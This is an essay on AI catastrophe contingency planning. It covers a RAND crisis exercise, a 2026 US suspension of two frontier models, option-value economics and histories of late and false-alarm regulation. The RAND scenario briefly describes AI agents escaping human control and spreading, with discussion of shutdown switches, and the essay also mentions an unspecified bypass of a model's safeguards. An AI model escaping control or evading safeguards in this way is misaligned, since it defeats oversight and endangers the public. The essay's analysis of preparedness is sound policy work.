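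Zhang and colleagues think China is underprepared for catastrophes because its current rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security. They propose requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks with capability thresholds. These if-then commitments would supply the first two phases of a national plan. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That comparison fairly describes the measures' limits, since a country also needs the equivalent of fire escapes, which a company's safety framework can't provide.

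### What officials lacked in a rehearsal

RAND rehearsed such a crisis four times in 2025, starting in the spring. Smith and colleagues asked participants to play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents are acting without human control and spreading around the world.

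Participants in every run argued about attribution, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a military move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if an AI had escaped. They found some steps that made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

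Participants wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but didn't know which ones those were, who could reach them, or whether the government could coordinate the shutdown. Many thought the government would need AI companies' help to analyse the agents, because those companies have most of the expertise. In one run, participants realized that the agents had probably compromised the communications system they planned to use. Some wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

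It is useful to discover these things in an exercise, but RAND wrote the scenario, and participants who face an attack on infrastructure will naturally ask for stronger infrastructure. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official among 12 people. Still, participants in all four runs wanted a private channel to China, which the planned hotline could provide.

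### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A year later, the US government took two of the most capable AI models off the market without a published playbook. Donald Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, then design a process for developers to voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause ruling out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

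Ten days later, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. This account comes from the company that lost the most from the order, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

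The government used export controls, which can apply even inside the United States when a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether these controls fit this case. The Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to outputs that don't yet exist is not a release of technology. It could in principle have added the models themselves to its control list, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The June 2 order offered no firmer basis because, as Just Security notes, it invoked no statute that would allow mandatory approval of models.

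No published trigger or plan governed the withdrawal of Fable 5. The process in the executive order was unfinished, voluntary and meant for unreleased models, but Fable 5 was already on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, said no formal testing or agreed threshold supported it, and traced it to a report apparently from Amazon. A classified plan may have existed, but neither Anthropic nor its customers could have prepared for it.

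The order contained the models quickly because Anthropic ran them on computers it controlled or rented and could turn them off at once. But the other parts of a playbook were missing. Customers had no warning, and outsiders couldn't tell what finding would end the suspension. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned on July 1.

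The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials have a reason to keep the questions in a cyber test secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass it. They have much less reason to keep the threshold, the procedure and the grounds for appeal secret, because nobody outside the government could check whether officials followed them.

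### How plans fail

The June order also illustrates the most serious objection to playbooks, that they create powers officials can abuse. Transformer could not tell whether the government had acted for safety or to hurt a company it disliked. Shutdown switches built into networked products to stop a rogue AI could also let a government silence its critics. Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed such switches.

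This objection is hard to answer within capability-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues tell raters to imagine a "good-faith government" when deciding at what point a capability would come into use. But one of their four classes of danger is the concentration of power, which a government might itself cause. The externalities scale can count harm that an honest government causes by accident, but it can't easily account for deliberate harm by a dishonest one. Keeping emergency powers narrow, with a published trigger, automatic expiry and quick court review, would reduce the danger but might slow the response.

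Defenders of playbooks can reply that officials can still act without a plan. In June they had no public plan and still found a law to use. A published plan would at least have given Anthropic commitments to hold officials to.

Plans may also fit the wrong event. Influenza topped Britain's risk register before Covid-19, a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Capability-based planning partly addresses this problem, but planners still choose the axes along which scenarios vary, and a crisis can differ in a way that none of them covers. Scenarios also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues note that the American scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

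Officials may also never use the plan. Chatham House wants ready-made tools for an AI crisis because improvisation would probably take too long, but it accepts that their use will still depend on political will at the time. Mengesha and colleagues' method doesn't specify triggers, so a government could follow it faithfully, build the right capabilities and still argue about whether it was time to use them.

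RAND's participants asked for playbooks, but their request is weaker evidence than seeing a playbook help. Smith and colleagues proposed giving later groups ready-made plans to criticize. If some groups had a plan and others faced the same crisis without one, researchers could see whether the plan led to faster and better decisions, or whether people dropped it as soon as it stopped matching the facts.

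## What waiting costs and what acting early costs

A contingency playbook lets a government put off its most expensive measures until a crisis begins. This saves money if the warning comes in time, but may lead to large losses if it doesn't. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first for forests and roads and later for climate change and AI. They can't use their models to determine how dangerous AI is, but they can use them to identify which facts the choice between waiting and acting early should depend on.

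### Keeping a choice open

Information is valuable when it could change a decision. A test may be worth a lot if a low score would lead a company to release a model, but it is worth nothing for that decision if the company would withhold the model whatever the score.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied this idea to irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In a simpler example, adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a government can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing. If it waits, it will learn whether the forest is valuable, perhaps for the genetic information in its plants. Suppose that either finding is equally likely, and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

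| | Forest proves valuable | Forest proves ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear now** | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Preserve for good** | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| **Wait, then choose** | 320 (preserve) | 140 (clear late) | 230 |

A government that had to commit today would clear the forest, because clearing it is worth 200 and preserving it for good is worth 190. If the government can wait, it should, because waiting is worth 230. That is 40 more than preserving the forest for good, since the government can still farm the land if the forest turns out to be ordinary. Economists call this 40 the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value for someone who holds off at first. It is the average result of making the later choice after learning, minus the best average result of fixing that choice in advance, which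 for the forest is 230 minus 190. Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Option value disappears if there is nothing to learn. Its size is also uncertain, since the OECD found few estimates. In a study of Costa Rican forests, it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait and learn was worth more than three quarters of what respondents would pay for the cleanup.

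Publishing a model's weights is the AI decision most like clearing a forest. A company that holds the weights for another three months can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the company could learn in that time and what users would go without. Under the rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

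Sometimes people can learn about a risk only by going ahead with the action that creates it. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the reason to wait can then disappear, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A company likewise can't learn everything about how people will misuse a model while it is still in the laboratory. But it can learn some of this without an irreversible release, by running the model on its own servers and giving a small group access that it can later withdraw.

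### Why expecting to learn can argue either way

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) works out when the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay sacrifices and when it is a reason to be careful in the meantime. If scientists will know more in two years, either response may seem obviously right.

They compared two societies that use a product which may prove toxic. The harm depends on the total used over time, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. Both societies face the same risk, but only one expects better evidence before it has to decide how much to use later. They asked whether that society should use less of the product now than the other.

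Better evidence about a product's danger will let a society match its later precautions to that danger. The society can therefore expect to be better off, which gives it less reason to make sacrifices today and favors learning before acting. But its later use of the product will depend on what the evidence shows, which makes its future less predictable. People who save more when their income becomes less certain would respond by using less of the product now, which favors acting first.

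The balance between waiting and acting early depends on how strongly people dislike risk and on their prudence, which is their tendency to save against an uncertain future. If *v* is the satisfaction they get from consumption, their risk aversion is *A* = −*v″*/*v′* and their prudence is *P* = −*v‴*/*v″*. Even where nothing is irreversible, the prospect of better evidence justifies more caution now only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. That condition is also sufficient for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of harm. In the standard case, where people would put the same share of their wealth at risk however rich they were, the condition holds if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

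In one simulation, people with a coefficient of 0.5 expected a study that would shift the odds of serious harm from even to 70–30 in either direction. They cut their early use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when they could not reduce the accumulated stock later. With a coefficient of exactly 1, expecting a study changed early use only when the stock could not be reduced later. With a coefficient of 2 and a stock that could be reduced, people who expected better evidence used more of the product early on.

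This model suits harms that build up with exposure, such as growing dependence on an unreliable AI system, better than sudden catastrophes. Still, it is a good reason to doubt any argument for waiting or for acting that rests only on "we will soon know more." *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors caution in more cases than economists had recognized, but may not when people are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

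### What is hard to undo on each side

The forest example contains only one irreversible step. In AI policy, both acting and waiting can involve one.

If a government creates a licensing system and the danger proves minor, officials can repeal the law but can't recover the money they spent or the products that nobody developed. Gans (2024), who studied how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. When a government lifts its restrictions, as the United States did with encryption exports, firms can't recover the sales they lost.

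Time lost by acting early or by waiting also can't be recovered. If American companies pause for six months and a Chinese company catches up, ending the pause won't restore their lead. But if a government waits a year to improve security at data centres, it will have a year less experience with new defences when a dangerous model arrives. Money can speed up some of the work, but it may not replace that experience.

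The economics of irreversibility therefore doesn't always favor caution. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a policymaker should start with a smaller program if it would be hard to cut back later, and a larger one if it would be hard to expand. If both changes are hard, the best starting size could be smaller or larger. For AI, this favors starting early on things that take years to build, such as expertise in testing models, and being slower to adopt rules that would be hard to repeal.

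It also helps to ask how hard an effect is to undo. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, suggests asking how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could reverse it if they tried. A filter that blocks legitimate biology questions for a month does some permanent damage to someone's research, but a pandemic would do far more permanent damage.

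### Extreme outcomes

Averages can mislead if they leave out very unlikely disasters. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that nobody can learn from ordinary experience how likely such disasters are.

Suppose yearly losses follow a bell curve whose width must be estimated from past years. The true curve may be wider than the estimate, and allowing for this makes extreme losses more likely, which statisticians call a fat tail. More years of data improve the estimate of typical losses, but disasters are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well. Under Weitzman's assumptions, as losses approach ruin, people's need for extra income rises faster than the probability of those losses falls, so the amount they should give up to protect a little future income has no limit. He called this the dismal theorem and described it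 as a "generalized precautionary principle."

Weitzman had to put a value on the survival of civilization to get a finite answer. Nobody knows how to measure that value, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it is 1,000 times consumption per person, then by his formula people should give up about 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it is 100 times, which is roughly his figure for a single human life, they should give up about 33 percent.

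Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem depends on special assumptions, such as that zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit. Fat tails alone also aren't enough to produce the theorem's result. In Nordhaus's simplified version, expected welfare is finite with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.5 and a moderately fat tail, but has no lower limit with a coefficient of 3.5 and a somewhat fatter tail.

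Nordhaus also notes that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the chance of one should not affect how much people spend on deflecting the others. Pindyck adds in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, and that the infinite result disappears once the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. Weitzman had already argued that a ceiling only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where someone chooses to put the ceiling.

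Both sides think analysts should examine extreme outcomes, and Nordhaus says these are sometimes extremely important. But the theorem doesn't determine how much to spend on AI safety. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible disasters, although he thought climate change was more serious and admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He also asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. This question is close to Sunstein's objection to strong precaution.

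### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can move one sector at a time from an old technology to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back.

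In their model, society learns about the risk by waiting. In one example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and then in the others as confidence grows.

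Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology could not give it up. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises annual output growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the harm it can do grows along with its benefits, and because missing a few years of benefits matters less when the long-run benefits are very large. If the possible damage is small compared with output, a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

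Companies would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it first in the wrong places. For example, a social media platform might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A regulator could help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls.

The figure of 40 to 60 years is much less reliable than the reasoning behind it. Acemoglu and Lensman say the model's inputs are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society learns equally fast however widely it uses the technology. If early use teaches people about the danger, a trial in a few sectors may be better than waiting. Faster adoption may also be better if rules can prevent misuse. The assumption that an absence of bad news is a sign of safety is also doubtful for AI, because a year without bad news about one generation of AI models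 is weak evidence about the next.

Gans finds that tools applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. A court can order a company to compensate people whose data it lost, but it can't do much after a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. A government faces a possible AI catastrophe that would do harm *D* = 1,000. Acting in time costs *C* = 30 and averts the harm completely. There is a chance *p* = 0.05 that the danger is real. If it is real, there is a chance *s* that a warning comes early enough for the government to act.

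Acting now always costs 30. If the government waits and the danger is real, it pays 30 when the warning comes in time and suffers the full harm when it doesn't. On average, waiting costs

*p*[*sC* + (1 − *s*)*D*].

The government could also prepare, by paying 5 for better tests, triggers fixed in advance and a plan for responding.

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 30 |
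| Wait, *s* = 0.5 | 0.05 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1,000) | 25.75 |
| Wait, *s* = 0.3 | 0.05 × (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 1,000) | 35.45 |
| Prepare, raising *s* from 0.3 to 0.8 | 5 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 1,000) | 16.2 |
| The same, with false alarms | 16.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 30 | 21.9 |
| Prepare, raising *s* only to 0.4, with false alarms | 5 + 0.05 × (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 1,000) + 5.7 | 41.3 |

In the table, false alarms occur in 20 percent of the cases where there is no danger, and each leads the government to spend 30 unnecessarily. They add 5.7 to the average cost.

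Waiting costs less than acting now if the chance of a warning coming in time is above about 41 percent. Good preparation is better than either, even with the false alarms. But preparation that barely improves the warning is the worst choice in the table, because the government pays for the plan and the false alarms and still usually misses the danger. Under these assumptions, preparation has to raise *s* from 0.3 to above 0.52 to beat waiting, and to above 0.63 to beat acting now. An if-then commitment with an unreliable test could easily fall short, and finding out whether it does requires evidence about the test.

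The cost of acting matters just as much. If a filter costing 5 would avert the harm, the government should require it at once, whether *s* is 0.3 or 0.5. If the only effective measure were a long halt costing 200, the government should wait at either value of *s*.

Two people can agree that the catastrophe would be terrible and still disagree about what to do. Someone who favors waiting for evidence may expect warnings to come in time, think the danger is probably unreal, or expect early rules to be expensive. Someone who favors precaution may disagree on only one of these points, and it would help to know which. The size of the harm also matters. If *D* were 10,000, waiting would be better than acting now only if the chance of a timely warning were above 94 percent.

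### What the example leaves out

The example uses a single value for *p*, which is exactly what people dispute. Varying it shows which choices would be bad mistakes.

| Average cost | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, *s* = 0.3 | 7.09 | 35.45 | 70.9 |
| Prepare, *s* = 0.8, with false alarms | 13.18 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

Good preparation has the lowest cost only in the middle column, but it is close to the lowest in the others. Acting now costs about 23 more than the best option if the danger is unlikely, and waiting costs about 41 more if the danger is likelier than most people think. People who disagree about *p* may therefore still agree to prepare, provided they think the preparation would work.

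The example also leaves out partial measures. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop a piece of land by degrees. Suppose a filter costing 5 would halve the harm from a missed warning. Waiting with the filter would cost 22.95 when *s* is 0.3, less than waiting without it or acting fully now.

A single loss of 30 can't adequately represent the effects of delaying a model, because people lose more of its benefits with each month of delay. *C* therefore depends on how long the restriction lasts, and is lower if the government can lift it. If the government could recover half the 30 whenever it learned that there was no danger, the average loss from acting now would be 15.75, well below the 25.75 from waiting with even odds of a warning. Waiting may also increase the loss from the response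 itself. If an emergency response caused a loss of 100 instead of 30, the average loss from waiting would rise only slightly, to 27.5 with the same odds, because the government would rarely need to respond.

The example's most serious omission is rivals. It assumes that acting averts the harm, but a careful company can't guarantee this if someone else is building the same system. Suppose that half the time a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. Acting now then costs 55 on average, compared with 50 for never acting and 42.95 for waiting with *s* = 0.3. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain more generally why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, even where they would be efficient. An agreement that also restrained the rival would make acting worthwhile again, as long as its cost stayed near 30 and the rival kept to it.

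## How often regulators acted too late or on a false alarm

Whether to wait or act early depends partly on how often warnings prove right and how often governments act on them in time. Nobody knows either figure for AI. But regulators have received warnings about fuels, chemicals, foods and medicines for more than a century, and several research teams have studied how those warnings turned out.

### A century of late action

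The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts on each hazard to find out when the early warnings came, what people did with them, and what costs and benefits followed. It published a second volume in 2013, and the two together contain 34 case studies.

The first volume, also sold as *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century* (2013), opens with asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the "evil effects" of asbestos dust. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed." Britain banned white asbestos, the last type in common use, in 1999. The next year, the family of a surgeon who had died at 47 won £1.15 million in compensation.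 He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital.

Deane could not have known that asbestos causes mesothelioma, the cancer that killed the surgeon, so people spent part of that century learning how bad the hazard was. But the ban came 65 years after Legge looked back on the missed opportunities.

Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Some senior public health scientists warned against it in 1925, and the European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the industry had a virtual monopoly on leaded petrol research until the 1970s. Herbert Needleman then measured the lead in children's baby teeth and linked it to lower IQ. In the 1980s, US government economists converted the lost IQ into lost earnings, which helped persuade the Reagan administration to phase out leaded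 petrol.

Andersen and Clubb use the same method in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*. A child who loses one IQ point earns about 2 to 3 percent less over a lifetime. They estimate the damage at €1.50 per gram of lead that cars released in cities. Until the 1970s, a litre of petrol contained about a gram of lead. For EU countries, that implies a yearly loss of about 4 to 6 percent of economic output.

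Most of those earnings are decades away, so the estimate depends on how much less a future euro counts than a present one. Andersen and Clubb reduced future earnings by 1.4 percent a year. The US study used 10 percent and estimated 8 cents a gram in 1983 dollars, while a European study that made no reduction estimated €5.90. The delay looks unwise under any of these estimates. Less harmful additives were available, but companies could not patent them and would have earned less from them.

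Regulators did act promptly on a hormone drug, an ingredient of plastic and a pesticide, in each case after four to seven people had developed very rare cancers or, with the pesticide, low sperm counts. Doctors could hardly mistake such unusual clusters for chance. Lead, by contrast, lowered the IQ of a great many children by a few points each, which no doctor could have noticed in a single child. Waiting for evidence works much better when the harm first appears as an unmistakable illness in a few people.

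The two volumes are good evidence of how delay happens and what harm it can cause, but not of how often it happens, because the editors mostly chose hazards that had already proved real. By the European Environment Agency's own count, only five of the 34 cases describe precautionary action, including European rules on genetically modified crops and a 1984 French ban on TBT, a toxic compound in ship paint.

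### Eighty-eight claimed false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for such examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of these claims came from a few authors critical of regulation.

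Hansen and Tickner recount the study for the second volume in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and imposed measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers checked each case against reviews by international panels, then by national agencies, and used journal articles where there were no such reviews.

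| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still disagreed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four genuine false alarms were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to ruin much of the harvest, as had happened in 1970. The blight returned but did far less damage. In 1976 the government began vaccinating the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which gave rats bladder cancer through a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The Food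 and Drug Administration was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria, although the evidence indicated that irradiated food was safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop regulators from taking warranted precautions. Their review does show that critics' lists of false alarms were unreliable, since the lists included global warming and ozone depletion. The nitrite case also suggests that regulators can sometimes reduce a risk without giving up the benefit. Nitrites prevent botulism but can form carcinogens, so in 1978 officials required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by about four fifths, and the meat remained protected against botulism.

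But the figure of 4 out of 88 measures only how often complaints about precautionary rules met a strict definition. To find how often the rules themselves were unnecessary, the researchers would have needed a list of rules that included those nobody complained about.

The definition also rules out calling a case a false alarm while scientists still disagree about the risk, however expensive the response. If regulators had acted in all 32 disputed cases and every one of those risks later proved absent, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the 88 cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort the cases differently, and they published their verdicts so that people could check them.

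The definition of a false alarm also excludes costly overreactions to small dangers. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, though a 1996 federal review found no known harm to most other forests. A rule against a real risk is not a false alarm under this definition, even if it costs a hundred times what it saves.

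Alarms that regulators rightly ignored can also do harm. No health agency restricted the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, so Hansen and Tickner exclude the case. Yet so many British parents refused the vaccine that vaccination rates fell. Mazur, who has studied past health scares, adds that false alarms make regulators less credible, which makes it harder to deal with the next risk.

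### Benefits that nobody received

The European Environment Agency says that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the harm from inaction is harder to see and comes later. This is true of what a company spends to comply with a rule, but much less true of the benefits people lose because of it. The surgeon's family knew what had killed him and could sue, but someone who got food poisoning in 1975 had no way of knowing whether irradiation would have prevented it.

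Hansen and Tickner found no complete estimate of what the delay in approving food irradiation cost. One American calculation put the savings from irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry at up to $50 million a year. They argue that cleaner farms and factories might have prevented the same illnesses, and that shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food. Both points reduce the loss that can fairly be blamed on regulators, but neither shows that the loss was small.

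Nuclear power may be a far more expensive example. Critics such as John Graham argue that after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, excessive caution stopped construction of new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that the decline began earlier. By September 1974, power companies had planned or begun 191 reactors and delayed 57 of them by at least a year. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner add that the dangers were real, as Chernobyl and Fukushima showed, and that radioactive waste remains a problem.

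The dates are good evidence that Three Mile Island did not start the decline. They don't show how much safety rules added to the cost of a reactor, or how many reactors companies would have built after 1979 under lighter rules. Hansen and Tickner also don't estimate how many people died from the pollution of coal plants that reactors could have replaced. Without that number, nobody can say whether the caution prevented more deaths than it caused.

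The European Environment Agency counts Europe's rules on genetically modified crops as an example of precaution, critics call them over-regulation, and Hansen and Tickner put the crops among the disputed cases. Supporters of caution could point to how little research had gone into the risks. About 1 percent of the $1.8 billion that the US Department of Agriculture spent on biotechnology research from 1992 to 2002 went to studying risk. In 2009, 26 American academics complained that they could not get access to company-owned seeds. The lack of reported harm was therefore weaker evidence that the crops were safe.

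In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The fear of eating them therefore looks like a false alarm, although the finding does not settle concerns about wildlife or farming. The harm from Europe's caution is harder to measure because nobody can count the crops that companies never developed for European farmers.

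### Demands for more proof

Hansen and Tickner suspect that companies are part of the reason so many risks were mistakenly called false alarms, since some recruited scientists and media experts to deny risks. The tobacco industry is the clearest case, and one of its executives wrote that "doubt is our product." Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The same year, cigarette makers paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty, although research they privately funded supported the link between smoking and disease.

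The first federal warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous" to health. Tobacco companies had lobbied for this wording and opposed stronger warnings, including a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

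Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. An engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt." Six months later, in 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels.

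Tobacco and fossil fuel companies disputed different kinds of evidence. By 1954 researchers had counted deaths among smokers, so the tobacco industry was denying harm that had already been measured. Most of the damage from fossil fuels was still to come, and the warnings came largely from models. Fossil fuels are therefore the closer parallel to an AI catastrophe, although climate models rest on much firmer theory than AI forecasts do.

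Bommasani and colleagues draw partly on these histories for their recommendations about disclosure and outside evaluation. They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because tobacco companies continued to mislead people after independent scientists had published the evidence. They also cite the oil companies' accurate projections as a reason to count models as evidence. They do not assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI developers have called for transparency.

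Bommasani and colleagues balance these failures with three examples of regulation that worked: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Seat belts now save more than 8,900 American lives a year without making cars unaffordable. But the California report includes no history of a costly false alarm, so a legislator who read only its histories would probably underestimate that danger. People who asked for better evidence about saccharin in 1977 were right, so a demand for more proof isn't always a delaying tactic.

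### One hundred risks chosen at random

Handpicked cases have also misled people about which governments are more cautious. According to an article in The Regulatory Review, American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and European rules have generally been stricter since. The political scientist David Vogel defends this view with detailed case studies.

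In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues compared how strictly the two regulated a random sample of 100 risks. They gathered almost 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged duplicates and removed entries about other regions, which left 2,878 distinct risks to draw from. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers judged which side had stricter rules on each risk. They scored the risk +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell.

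The average over the whole period was close to zero. Europe became relatively more cautious about 21 risks and the United States about 14. The two were equally strict throughout in 33 cases, though the researchers found no information on either side for 12 of these. By 2004 Europe's average lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1.

*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only five of the 100 risks followed Vogel's pattern, in which the United States was stricter at first and Europe later. Vogel replied that he was writing about important risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues then looked only at the roughly 80 risks in their sample that involved business, and found the same five cases. They hadn't weighted the risks by importance, but they noted that the United States had become stricter about tobacco and fine-particle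 pollution, which are among the deadliest risks.

The comparison can't show whether either side acted in time. Hammitt and colleagues recorded when governments passed rules, but not when the warnings began or whether anyone enforced the rules. If Europe and the United States had both ignored asbestos for decades, the score would have been zero every year. But the study does show that researchers can sample risks without first knowing how they turned out. *Late lessons* and the collections of false alarms did not sample risks this way.

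### What the surveys can say about base rates

Allan Mazur's study of health scares comes closest to providing a base rate for warnings, meaning the share of similar past warnings that proved valid. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur reviewed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book. With decades of hindsight, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Lawless made the list before many of the answers were clear, so it is less biased toward either kind of error than the other collections.

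| Survey | How cases got in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Environment Agency | Editors chose them, mostly as real hazards | 5 of 34 were precautionary actions |
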